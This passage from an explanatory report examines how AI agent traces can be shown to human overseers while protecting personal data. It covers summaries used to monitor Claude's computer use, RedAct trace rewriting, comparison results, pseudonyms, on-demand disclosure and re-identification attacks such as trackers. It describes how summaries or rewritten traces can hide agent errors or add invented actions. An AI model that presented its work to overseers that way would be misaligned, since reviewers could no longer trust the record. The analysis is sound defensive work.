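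Readers can also work out hidden counts, as with the table of claims by city. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

The outside studies also showed how coarsening can hide the system's mistakes. Anthropic says badly worded questions can put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The teams first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

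Descriptions can also exaggerate. Anthropic warns that a summary may describe a reply that agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where there is none. A reviewer who relied on such summaries could reject good work as well as approve bad work. The 2024 accuracy figures don't show how often this happens, because they cover only descriptions of a conversation's topic, not judgements of the model's behaviour.

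### Summaries of one user's activity

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system for overseeing Claude when it operates a computer. Clicking a button on a website may be part of a harmless test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer often can't tell which from a single interaction, and there are too many interactions for a person to read them all.

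A language model first summarizes each interaction, reducing as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. This summary records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the report suggests a violation reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding.

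Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, though these figures include summaries with minor gaps. Sumers and colleagues don't give these figures for reports on whole users, which are harder to check because they contain more inference.

These summaries save reviewers time, but Anthropic applies the same access controls to them as to the original conversations. An insurer should be equally cautious, since a summary of one patient's claim still describes that patient.

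### Rewriting traces to hide know-how

A trace can also reveal how a company does its work, including its formulas, thresholds and choice of tools. RedAct, a system from June 2026, rewrites traces to conceal this know-how while keeping evidence for an audit. The paper that describes it, *REDACT*, shares its title with a separate test of detection tools.

One language model reads the company's private instructions for the agent and lists the details to protect, and a person removes duplicates. Another model then rewrites the agent's messages in more general terms. It has to preserve the final answer, the order of the steps and the evidence of which tools the agent used. The program rejects any rewrite that changes the final answer.

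The researchers tested whether other agents could learn from the traces in 75 specialised tasks. Agents given the original traces gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the benefit that the private instructions provide. Agents given the rewritten traces did slightly worse than agents without any help. The rewritten traces still contained 29.4% of the protected details.

The rewritten traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the audit evidence, such as final answers, tool names and required output fields. But two people rated 50 of the traces for usefulness in an audit, and their average score was only 6.48 out of 10. A score of 5 to 6 means that a reader can roughly follow the agent's work but can't locate concrete errors, and 7 to 8 means that the workflow is clear but some details are missing. One rewritten trace replaced the code of an analysis program with "created analysis script", so a reader could not find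 mistakes in the code.

The benchmark used only traces from successful runs, so the experiment could not show whether evidence of an error survives. In the insurance claim, RedAct would keep the final payment of €1,420 but could replace the invoice amount with "read the invoice", because its instructions include generalising intermediate values.

An oversight display would also need to drop two of RedAct's features. RedAct instructs its rewriting model not to signal that it has hidden anything, so a reviewer can't tell whether a step was vague originally or the model generalised it. RedAct also adds harmless actions that the agent never took, such as a check of the software environment, to some traces. These help the company prove later that someone copied its traces, but a reviewer would be judging the agent partly on invented actions.

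### When the summary leaves out the error

A summary can be accurate and still hide the error. "The agent read the invoice and proposed a payment within the policy limit" is true of the overpaid claim but would also be true of a correct one, so a display with only this sentence is not enough to reveal the error.

This objection remains even when summaries score highly for completeness. The raters in Sumers and colleagues' study judged whether summaries contained enough to assess harmful use. A summary can meet that standard without mentioning that two amounts differ. Their 98% is also an average over many interactions, and errors may be concentrated in long and complicated cases, where Tamkin and colleagues found most of the omissions.

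People can miss an error in a full trace too, because they skim it. A summary can also reveal problems that nobody listed in advance. For example, Anthropic's monitoring system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover them. The case for summaries is therefore strongest when the record is too long to read and the problem is obvious once someone looks. It is weaker for an error like two swapped digits in a short claim, which is quick to read but easy to misread.

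Links to the original record help a reviewer check what a summary includes, but an omitted fact has no link. Random samples could reveal omissions, but Sumers and colleagues' reviewers read a random sample only after a report had raised a concern. If a report wrongly made a user look harmless, this procedure would not correct the error. The random sample of complete files suggested earlier avoids this problem because it includes claims whose summaries look fine.

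An insurer can prevent many omissions by having the exporter copy the decisive fields, such as the invoice and payment amounts, directly into the display, so that a model summarises only the rest. To measure what the summaries still leave out, the insurer can plant errors in test claims and check whether each one is visible in the summary. If all 150 planted errors are visible, the insurer can be about 95% confident that summaries hide fewer than 2% of such errors, because 0.98^150 is about 5%.

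## Replacing data with comparison results and pseudonyms

Many errors are mismatches between two values, and an exporter can report a mismatch without showing either value. In the insurance claim, it could compare the values and display two lines, "payment equals invoice: no" and "payee is policyholder: no". Each line is a comparison result, the answer to a check on hidden values. These two results alert the reviewer to the swapped digits and the wrong payee without showing any name, account number or amount.

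Comparing exact values also finds errors that coarsening hides. If amounts are shown in €100 bands, a €1 overpayment is visible only 1% of the time, but a direct comparison always finds it.

### What a comparison result exposes

If the right verdict depends only on whether two hidden values match, the reviewer needs to see only whether they match. A display that exposes less would not be enough, because any display that lets the reviewer reach the right verdict also reveals whether the values match.

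The exporter could also run the check for excluded treatments, which accounted for 8 of the 10 exposure points in the field minimization example. If the insurer assigned 2 points to the line "treatment covered: no", the set of options with the least exposure would total 4 points instead of 10. The line still exposes something. If the policy excludes only four treatments, a reviewer who sees "no" knows that the patient had one of those four. The check also works only where the policy's wording settles whether a treatment is covered. Somebody has to read the file to judge whether an eyelid operation was cosmetic or medically necessary.

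Many comparison results together can reveal the hidden value. If reviewers could write their own checks, such as "payment above €1,000", each answer could halve the range of possible amounts. Eleven answers would be enough to find any whole-euro payment up to €2,000, because 2^11 is 2,048. A reviewer could also guess a diagnosis and ask whether it is right. The insurer should therefore fix the list of checks in advance.

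A reviewer can correct some errors without seeing the values. For example, the display could offer the option "pay the invoiced amount to the account on file", and the payment system would fill in the amount and the account number. The reviewer then wouldn't need to type the account number into a reply that the agent will read.

### Comparison results in bank transfers

Bank customers in Europe already use comparison results. Since October 2025, banks have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a euro transfer. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payee's bank can answer "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". The last answer keeps a check that couldn't be completed from looking like one that passed. An oversight display needs an equivalent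 for cases such as an unreadable invoice.

A close match shows the payer the name registered for the account. This helps someone who has mistyped the name, but it also reveals the exact name to anyone who knows the account number and enters a similar name. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because names often differ for harmless reasons. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* mentions typing errors, special characters, shared accounts and people who don't go by their official name.

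*Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports that the service handled 57.4 million of these checks between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of Latvia's population had noticed the checks, and half of those said that such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. These are self-reports from people dealing with their own money, and a reviewer who handles dozens of strangers' claims a day may pay less attention to a warning.

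The bank check would miss the wrong payee in the invented claim, because it compares names and the two policyholders share one.

### Pseudonyms and their scope

A pseudonym is a made-up token that consistently replaces an identifier within a stated scope. If the display calls the patient K4 and the payee K9, the reviewer can see that they are different people without learning who they are. Because the reviewer makes the comparison, they can also make comparisons nobody planned, and might notice that K9 is also the doctor who signed the invoice.

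The scope determines which comparisons are possible and which records a reader can link.

| Scope of the pseudonym | Errors the reviewer can find | What the reviewer can link |
|---|---|---|
| One mention | no mismatches between people | nothing |
| One claim | wrong payee | nothing beyond the claim |
| One batch, such as a day's claims | also an invoice paid twice that day | one person's claims from that day |
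| Everywhere | also an invoice paid twice months apart | one person's whole history of claims |

The narrowest scope corresponds to what *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls fully-randomized pseudonymisation. It can't help reviewers find a wrong payee, because the patient and the payee have different tokens even when they are the same person. EU data protection authorities use a similar scale. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* lists person pseudonyms that stay the same throughout, relationship pseudonyms that vary with the context, and transaction pseudonyms that change each time.

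Using one pseudonym across more claims makes people easier to identify, since each linked claim can narrow the anonymity set, the group of people the pseudonym could refer to. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policyholders, and each claim shows a clue, such as a region, that fits one in ten of them. One claim could then belong to about 10,000 people. If a pseudonym links five claims with unrelated clues, only about one other person would fit all five by chance (100,000 × 0.1^5). A reviewer who recognises the patient in any of these claims can also read that patient's diagnoses in the rest.

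An insurer should therefore choose the narrowest scope that still reveals the errors it cares about. To find double payments, the exporter can search the old claims itself and report "invoice already paid: yes", so the insurer doesn't need pseudonyms that last for years.

Tokens can also be reversed if the exporter calculates them from the identifier alone, because anyone who knows the formula can try every possible identifier until one produces the same token. *PEEPLL* (2019), which describes a system for pseudonymising event records, notes that this takes only reasonable effort when a field has few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, for example. The exporter can instead choose tokens at random and keep a lookup table, or add a secret key to the formula. If it uses a new key for each claim, the same identifier gets a different pseudonym in each one.

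Readers can sometimes get around pseudonyms by taking a phrase from a de-identified document and searching for it in the original collection. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes this attack and a defence, which finds short sequences of words, and combinations of them, that occur in fewer than k documents and rephrases them. The defence greatly reduces the risk of linkage, but more sophisticated attacks remain possible for someone with the full collection. An insurer can also keep reviewers from searching the original e-mails.

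### Pseudonyms in EU law

EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) describes a use of pseudonyms that closely resembles an oversight display. A company's app gives medical advice based on users' symptoms, and a quality-control team that sees only pseudonymised data checks whether the advice follows medical guidelines. If a user needs to know that the advice was wrong, the team passes the pseudonym and a message to another team, which can look up the user and send the message without revealing the user's identity to the reviewers.

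The same document says that pseudonymised data remain personal data if additional information can link them to someone, even when another party holds that information. *Pseudonymisation* (Wery, 2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice has since qualified this by holding that such data can stop being personal for the recipient. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou), the draft EU guidelines on anonymisation similarly allow the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. As explained earlier, contractors who review claims for an insurer probably don't benefit from this.

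### How Xu and colleagues compared exports

The best direct evidence on both methods comes from the benchmark by Xu and colleagues that includes the mix-up of customers A and B. Its three workflows use synthetic customers. One delivers selected records from a file, another reconciles customers' totals, and the third adds up transactions for a report.

The researchers planted seven families of fault. Four affect how a workflow runs: wrong settings for reading a file, outdated references, incomplete scans and the wrong way of writing the output. A fifth changes values. In the other two, the workflow selects the wrong customer or mixes in another customer's records. The main test had 240 workflow runs, 30 for each family and 30 without a fault. The researchers rendered each run under 15 export policies. They added five of these policies, including the pseudonyms, after the original test.

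No human reviewers took part. A diagnostic program with fixed rules read each export and could propose up to two changes to one stage of the workflow. A separate program then applied the changes to a copy, reran the workflow and checked the output. Attack programs tried to pick out the requested customer from a list of 32 candidates.

The next table follows the mix-up, in which the workflow delivered 16 of B's records instead of 64 of A's, through five exports.

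| Export | Evidence of the mix-up | Output after the program's decision | Could the attack find A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | the request names A, and the records name B | 64 of A's records | exposed, but tied with two other customers |
| Pattern-based redaction | placeholders replace both identifiers | 16 of B's records | yes, as the only top candidate |
| Removal of selected fields | the fields that name the customers are gone | 16 of B's records | exposed, but tied with B |
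| Comparison results | no record belongs to the requested customer | 64 of A's records | no |
| Pseudonyms for one execution | the request and the records have different tokens | 64 of A's records | no |

Both kinds of redaction removed the evidence and left A's identity exposed. Two identical placeholders don't prove that two customers are the same, so the program treated the comparison as unknown and changed nothing. But a notification in the trace still contained A's encoded e-mail address, which the attack decoded.

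With the other three exports, the diagnostic program specified that the workflow should select the "requested" customer. The program that applied the change looked up that customer in the original request, so the diagnostic program never needed A's identity. The option to pay "the account on file" would work the same way.

### Repairs and identifications

The next table gives the results for eight of the exports. Twenty of the 210 faults didn't affect the output, so a program that never changed anything would still get 20 right. The last column counts cases where the attack found the customer's complete identifier or e-mail address, even if other customers scored equally high.

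| Export | Correct output, out of 210 faults | Customer uniquely identified, out of 240 | Customer directly exposed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Removal of selected fields | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, a redaction tool | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison results | 210 | 0 | 0 |
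| Pseudonyms for one execution | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The raw trace exposes the requested customer every time but has only 65 unique identifications, because the attack counts an identification as unique only if that customer alone has the highest score. Raw traces often name other customers too, which produces ties. Redaction can remove the other names but leave one clue to the requested customer, so it can produce more unique identifications than the raw trace. The raw trace is still not more private, since it exposes several people instead of one.

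Pattern-based redaction and field removal lost 70 of the 210 repairs: all 60 in cases where the workflow mixed up customers, and 10 in cases where it changed values. With metadata alone, the program could still repair most faults in how a workflow ran, because row counts, settings and error messages revealed them. An insurer that worries only about such faults could leave out the customers' records.

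The identification scores of zero depend on what the attack searched for. After pattern-based redaction, the attack identified 49 customers when it searched only for basic forms of identifiers, and 225 when it also undid common disguises, such as "at" in place of the @ sign. Xu and colleagues designed the pseudonyms to cover the same forms that the attack searched for. A language model with access to other information might find clues that the attack missed.

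### A program by other hands

The perfect repair score for comparison results may also be too favourable, because the researchers chose the comparisons and the program's rules from the same vocabulary. They therefore tested a separately written program on 42 other faulty cases. It repaired all 42 with the raw trace or with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison results, and 28 with either kind of redaction. The researchers had decided beforehand that an export could lose at most two repairs, so comparison results, which lost three, narrowly failed.

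In two of the three lost cases, the workflow used the wrong delimiter, the character that separates columns in a file. The export kept the error message but left out the delimiter setting, so the program couldn't identify what to change.

In the other case, the workflow had selected the wrong customer, and correct comparison results misled the program. The source and the output had the same number of transactions but different totals, so the program treated the amounts as a second error to repair. But the totals differed only because the transactions belonged to different people. Two repair plans tied for first place under the program's rules. Both would have selected the right customer, but each also included a different unnecessary change, so the program did nothing. With pseudonyms, it could detect from the transaction numbers that the two sets of records were different, and it ignored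 the totals.

The same confusion could arise in an insurance claim. If the agent has attached another patient's invoice, a reviewer may read "payment equals invoice: no" as a wrong amount. The exporter should first check that the invoice belongs to the claim. If it doesn't, the exporter should mark the amount comparison as not applicable.

Xu and colleagues also ran 144 executions in which a small language model operated the workflows. They then used a model-based classifier to identify the fault from each trace. It was right 30 times with comparison results and 26 times with metadata only, a difference that could easily be chance. Random guessing among the eight possible answers would be right about 18 times. So a display that works for a program with suitable rules may not help another reader, and an insurer would have to test its display on its own reviewers.

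After an exporter had removed the obvious fields from these traces, the agent's explanations, its tool calls and the tools' responses still exposed the requested customer in 127 of the 144 executions. If the exporter replaces a name with K4 in one field, it has to do the same everywhere the agent mentions that person.

### Linking traces and counting rows

Another attack was an attempt to tell whether two traces concerned the same customer and the same input data. The next table gives its scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of matching and non-matching pairs.

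| Export | File workflow | Reconciliation workflow | Aggregation workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison results | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Pseudonyms for one execution | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Pseudonyms for the whole set of executions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pseudonyms with the widest scope made linkage perfect, and narrow scope didn't always prevent it. The attack could also use digests, which are short codes calculated from data, with identical data always giving the same code. The researchers didn't measure how much digests contributed. Matching pairs shared input data as well as a customer, so the scores don't isolate how well the attack recognised a person.

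*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that testing for linkage is largely redundant if one already tests what an attacker can infer about people. In a review queue, the harm does come mostly from inference, such as reading a person's whole medical history after recognising one of their claims. But an insurer can't anticipate every inference, so a high linkage score is still a useful warning.

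None of the 15 exports stopped the attacker who already knows how many rows each customer has. If only one customer has 64 rows, an export that records 64 selected rows identifies that customer, regardless of how it handles names. The attack uniquely identified the requested customer in 97 of the 240 executions under each policy, including metadata only.

Xu and colleagues stopped the attack by removing seven counters, such as the numbers of rows and bytes, from the export with comparison results. The attack then found no match in any of the 240 executions, and the original program still produced the correct output for all 210 faults. But they didn't test the independent program on this reduced export or repeat the linkage attack. The export also kept some other counts, including the number of negative amounts, which a better-informed attacker might use. In an insurance display, a line such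 as "47 earlier claims" could identify a patient in the same way.

### Errors that no check covers

Comparison results, like field minimization, cover only listed errors, and the reviewer also depends on the exporter's checks being right. Suppose the clinic billed $1,240 and the agent pays €1,240. A check that compares only the numbers reports a match, while a reviewer looking at the invoice might notice the dollar sign. Checks can also rely on bad data. If a fraudster has replaced the patient's account number in the insurer's file, the check reports that a payment to the fraudster's account matches "the account on file". Banks' payee checks have similar gaps. Euro Security's *Introduction of Verification of Payee (VoP)* points out that they don't stop fraudsters who persuade victims to pay into an accomplice's account under the accomplice's correct name.

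The objection also raises the question of what the reviewer adds. A program that can tell that two amounts differ can block the payment itself, so a person adds something only where the comparison result doesn't settle the case. For instance, "Payee is policyholder: no" may mean there is an error or that the insurer is paying the clinic directly. To tell which, the reviewer needs more information, such as the payee's role in the claim.

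An insurer can guard against faulty checks by having a second team write its own versions from the original records. If each version misses 2% of mismatches and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 0.04%. But the failures are often related. Both versions may read the amount from the same bad scan, and if both teams work from the same list of errors to check for and it omits currency mismatches, neither version will compare the currencies. A second check therefore helps more with mistakes in the code than with gaps in the list.

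The random samples of complete files suggested earlier can reveal those gaps if the errors are common enough, and can also show whether the checks give correct answers. Suppose reviewers read 300 complete files for which the exporter reported a match, and find no mismatches. If they would have noticed every mismatch, the calculation used for summaries gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the exporter's reported matches are wrong. If they would have noticed only half, as in the study of web agents, the limit rises to about 2%.

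Reading complete files also exposes the data the checks were meant to hide, so the insurer should restrict who does it. In another example from the EDPB, researchers work with pseudonymised health data while a separate trust centre holds the means to match the pseudonyms to people. If a quality check requires the raw data, the trust centre reverses the pseudonyms. An insurer could similarly give the sampled files to a small team that doesn't handle the ordinary queue.

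The insurer can also rely less on the checks by showing values that expose little. The two amounts and their currencies identify nobody to most reviewers, so the display can show them beside the comparison result. A reviewer can then see a dollar sign or an implausible total. Pseudonyms limited to one claim can stand for the patient, the payee and the doctor, so the reviewer can notice an unexpected connection between them. But pseudonyms show only whether two identifiers are the same. If "Müller" and "Mueller" receive different pseudonyms, the reviewer sees two people where there may be one, and only a check on the hidden names can detect that the spellings are close.

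## Revealing data only on request

On-demand disclosure is a middle option between showing a value and hiding it permanently. The exporter hides every value at first, marks where values differ, and lets the reviewer open a value when the marks aren't enough to decide the case.

In the overpaid claim, the reviewer would see two masked amounts and a mark showing that two neighbouring digits are swapped. That is enough to stop the payment without opening either amount. If the money were instead about to go to the patient's son, who has the same name, the names would get a tick and a mark would show that the birth dates differ. The reviewer could then open the birth years to see whether they are decades apart, as for a father and son, or one digit apart, as after a typing error. The exporter can mark every field that appears in two records, so reviewers may also notice mismatches that nobody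 listed in advance.

### How MiNDFIRL works

A team led by researchers at Texas A&M University built a display of this kind, called MiNDFIRL, for record linkage, which means deciding whether two records concern the same person. For example, a hospital may have files for "Sanchez" and "Sanchez Jr" that could belong to one patient or two. Programs can match the clear cases, but people have to judge the rest, and they usually see every name and birth date in full.

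Kum, Ragan and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface*, describe how a reviewer uses the display:

1. The two records appear as rows, with every character masked. A tick means that a field is identical in both. Other symbols mark characters that differ, are missing or have changed places, and icons show how common each name is.
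2. When the reviewer points at a masked field, a meter at the top of the screen shows how much opening it would add to a running risk score.
3. The first click usually opens only the characters that differ, and a second click opens the whole field.
4. The system logs every click. If a manager has set a disclosure budget, which is a cap on total exposure, a red line on the meter shows the limit.
5. The reviewer decides whether the records belong to the same person and states how confident they are.

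*Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data by Quantifying the Actual Privacy* (Li, D'Souza and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of what each stage reveals.

| Field | Masked | Partly open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | one record has extra characters at the end | the extra characters are "JR" | SANCHEZ JR and SANCHEZ |
| Birth date | two parts of the date have changed places | 08/09 and 09/08, with the year hidden | 08/09/1964 and 09/08/1964 |
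| Race | the records differ | no partial stage | White and Asian |

Hidden values stay on the server until the reviewer asks for them, so nobody can find them by inspecting the program on the reviewer's computer. MiNDFIRL never shows sensitive attributes such as a diagnosis. It stores them apart from the identifying fields and connects the two with a random number.

Kum and colleagues designed the system partly to meet privacy laws, many of which limit disclosure to what a task requires. Project teams rarely know in advance which data they will need, so they often declare all of it necessary. With on-demand disclosure, the reviewer can decide whether each field of each record is needed, and a manager can check those decisions in the log.

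### The KAPR score

The number on the meter is the k-Anonymized Privacy Risk score, or KAPR. It combines how much of each record the reviewer has opened with how many records could still be the one shown:

K = κ/(N × D) × Σᵢ [(1/kᵢ) × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ]

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of characters revealed in field j of row i, and kᵢ is the size of that row's anonymity set. D is the number of fields, N is the number of rows, and κ is the minimum anonymity set size, which is 1 in the example below. Revealing more characters raises the score, and the score rises faster when few records match what is already visible.

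Li, D'Souza and colleagues illustrate the score with four records, two of which belong to the same person.

| Record | Name | Birth date | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | 08/09/1964 | Hispanic |
| 2 | Mark | 08/09/1964 | Hispanic |
| 3 | Mary | 09/08/1964 | Black |
| 4 | Mary | 09/08/1964 | Black |

Four records make six pairs, so the display has 12 rows. With three fields, N × D is 36. (The paper defines N as the number of records in the data, but its example uses the number of rows. With N = 4, the fully open score would be 2.25, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.)

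While everything is masked, every p is 0, so the score is 0. Suppose the reviewer opens the differing characters in every pair. In the pair of records 1 and 2, only the last letter of the name differs. For Mary, the reviewer sees "y", which is one of four characters and fits three of the four records. That row adds 1/36 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/432. For Mark, the "k" fits only one record, so the row adds 1/36 × 1/4 = 1/144, three times as much. All 12 rows add up to 31/432, or about 0.072.

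If the reviewer opens everything, six rows show a unique record, and each adds 1/12. The other six show record 3 or 4, which are identical, so each adds only 1/24. The total is 0.75.

The score does not count what the marks reveal. Only one of the six pairs has different names and identical birth dates, so a reader who knows the table can tell from the marks alone that the pair is records 1 and 2. The score is still 0 because no characters are open.

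The score can also be low even when a reviewer has seen one person's entire record, because it averages over all the rows. With 36 pairs of unique records, or 72 rows, a score of 7.85% could mean that the reviewer opened a little of every record or all of five or six. An insurer that used the score would need a separate limit for each data subject.

### How much people needed to open

In *Balancing Privacy and Information Disclosure in Interactive Record Linkage with Visual Masking* (2018), Ragan and colleagues tested fixed displays before they built the clickable one. According to Vital Record's *Behind the Mask*, 104 people judged mock records using displays that showed all, 30%, 7% or none of the data. The records included hard cases such as twins, changed surnames, and fathers and sons with the same name.

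In *An effective privacy enhanced interface to support record linkage decisions*, Kum, Ilangovan and colleagues report that people were right 84.1% of the time when they saw all the data and the marks, and 74.5% of the time when they saw only the marks. The marks therefore provided much of the evidence, but hiding the rest raised the error rate from 15.9% to 25.5%, an increase of 60%. There was no statistical difference in accuracy or time between people who saw 30% of the data and those who saw all of it. Accuracy was lower among people who saw 7%.

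The 2019 experiment let people choose which data to reveal. Kum, Ragan and colleagues made pairs of records from a county's voter lists and added typing errors, swapped fields and missing values. Each participant judged 36 pairs using one of five versions of the display. The researchers excluded two people who got more than one of six easy questions wrong, which left 120 participants.

| Version | People | Budget (KAPR) | Average KAPR used |
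|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 22 | none | 100% |
| Click to open, no meter | 23 | none | 7.85% |
| Click to open, with meter | 26 | none | 5.33% |
| Meter and loose budget | 26 | about 37% | 7.87% |
| Meter and tight budget | 23 | about 5% to 6.5% | 3.22% |

People who could open as much data as they liked reached an exposure score of only 7.85%, without a significant rise in errors or time. The researchers had set the loose budget to match the fixed display with 30% of the data, so letting people choose cut exposure to about a fifth of what that display would have caused.

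The effect of the meter is unclear. Average exposure was lower with it, but the p-value was 0.07, meaning a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time if the meter did nothing. The researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. Exposure was already so low without the meter that there was little left to reduce. Kum and colleagues also hope a visible, logged score will deter misuse, but they could not test this because nobody in the experiment had a reason to snoop.

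The tight budget caused significantly more errors than the loose one, though the p-value of 0.012 only just met the threshold. On average, people under the tight budget spent only 57.6% of it, perhaps because they were saving the rest for harder pairs later. People with a meter and no budget used 5.33% on average, which is within the range of the tight budget. So a cap set near the average need can still harm decisions, probably because some people and some cases need much more than the average.

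Six experts in record linkage also tried a short version with the loose budget. The five who normally had full access to personal data thought the system protected privacy better, with little or no loss of accuracy, but might take longer. One found it time-consuming to decide whether to open a field. Another rarely opened one because seeing more would not have made him more certain.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

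A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two displays were equally good. If the data would not be surprising, the displays may be equally good, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Kum and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an increase in errors from on-demand disclosure.

A rough calculation shows that they could have missed a 25% increase in errors. Suppose people make errors on 16% of pairs when everything is visible, as in the 2018 study, and on 20% when they have to click to reveal data. With 22 people in one group and 23 in the other, each judging 36 pairs, a test with a significance threshold of 0.0125 would detect this increase only about a third of the time. The calculation assumes that everyone in a group is equally skilled. Differences in skill would make the increase even harder to detect.

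To show that a display is good enough, an insurer has to decide beforehand how many extra errors it would accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Xu and colleagues set such a limit for their separately written program, and the comparison results narrowly failed to meet it. If the error rate is 16% with both displays, an insurer needs about 4,150 decisions per display, or about 115 people judging 36 pairs each, for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points.

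### Two projects without an answer key

In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answers for the records they used. *Privacy-by-design* (Kum, Ragan and colleagues, 2025) reports on two real projects in which the researchers did not know the answers. One looked for duplicates in hospital records in Houston. The other looked for them in a Birmingham, Alabama, university's data, which arthritis patients had entered in an app. A program settled the clear cases, then three teams of four reviewers judged the uncertain pairs, with a default budget of 30%.

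Two reviewers judged each pair independently, and two more judged it if the first two disagreed. If the four split evenly, the team discussed the pair.

| | Houston | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pairs | 303 | 187 |
| First two reviewers agreed | 83% | 58% |
| Settled by the first two, or by three of four | 94% | 86% |
| Pairs that went to discussion | 19 | 24 |
| Finally judged to be the same person | 232 (77%) | 84 (45%) |

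The teams agreed on every pair except one in Birmingham, which the manager decided. Reviewers completed both projects within the budget, though they sometimes wanted to consult full records. They used most of the budget on first names in Houston and e-mail addresses in Birmingham.

Kum and colleagues warn that the agreement rates may be inflated because people sometimes agree by chance. Two people who answered "same person" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of pairs (0.77² + 0.23²). If they gave that answer 45% of the time, they would agree on about 51%. By this rough standard, the first two reviewers did clearly better than chance in Houston but only slightly better in Birmingham. The next two reviewers produced a majority on about two thirds of the disputed pairs, while two coin tosses would have done so on half of them.

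Agreement among reviewers can show that a verdict doesn't depend on who reviews the case, and disagreement can identify cases that need more evidence, but agreement can't show that the verdict is right. If a display shows only the proposed payment and the policy limit, every reviewer will approve an overpaid claim that falls within the limit. Test claims with planted errors give better evidence of whether reviewers' verdicts are right.

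Reaching consensus also reduces privacy. During a discussion, MiNDFIRL shows the whole team every detail that any member has opened, and the manager can open more. A reviewer who opened nothing while working alone may therefore see a full name in the meeting. The insurer should count that as exposure to each person present.

### Totals that reveal one person

A reviewer who can choose what to ask for can also combine the answers, as in the tracker attacks on databases mentioned earlier. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how these attacks get around a database's refusal to answer questions about individuals.

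Their example is a database of 12 university employees. It refuses any question about fewer than two people, or about more than ten, since subtracting a nearly complete group from the total would isolate whoever was left out. Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The database won't give a total for that group of one, but it will answer two other questions:

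- The five women earn $90,000 in total.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total.

Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The second group is called a tracker. This tracker works only for Dodd, but a "general tracker" works for anyone in the database. It is a large group T that an attacker adds to a forbidden small group C so that the database will answer:

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

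The first two totals on the right count everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. If T is the men, the calculation for Dodd is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The attacker can add the totals for men and women to get the total for everyone.

Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. Raising the minimum group size enough to make the database safe would make it useless for statistics. An insurer that lets reviewers filter a claims dashboard faces the same attack, even if it never shows a total for fewer than, say, five claims.

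Reviewers can also combine what they open in different places. In the KAPR example, record 1 appears in three pairs. If a reviewer opens its name and birth date in the same row, only one record fits both, and the score rises by 0.056. If the reviewer opens the name in one pair and the birth date in another, three records fit the name and two fit the date, so the score rises by only 0.023. But a reviewer who can tell that both rows show the same record learns the same facts either way. The exporter should therefore calculate the anonymity set from everything it has shown that reviewer about the person, not from each row separately.

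### Refusals that reveal what they protect

A refusal can give away the answer, just as a blank can if it appears only for stigmatized diagnoses. In an example from Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a database holds three secret numbers and must keep anyone from learning any one of them. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. Knowing the largest number would reveal a particular value only if all three were equal, so the user can infer from the refusal that each number is 5.

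An oversight display can leak data in a similar way if the exporter refuses to open any postcode with fewer than five policyholders. If the insurer's region has only one such postcode, every refusal reveals which postcode was requested.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The database must base each decision to refuse only on the questions so far and the answers it has already given. The user knows these too, so they could predict every refusal and would learn nothing new from it. In Shmatikov's example, the user knows that three numbers sum to 15. If the largest were 5, revealing it would show that all three are 5, so the database must refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers are.

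The drawback is that the database also refuses harmless requests. If the numbers were 4, 5 and 6, it could have given the largest without revealing which of the three it was. An exporter that followed this rule would have to refuse to open any postcode if even one possible postcode had fewer than five policyholders. It could instead show every reviewer a shortened postcode.

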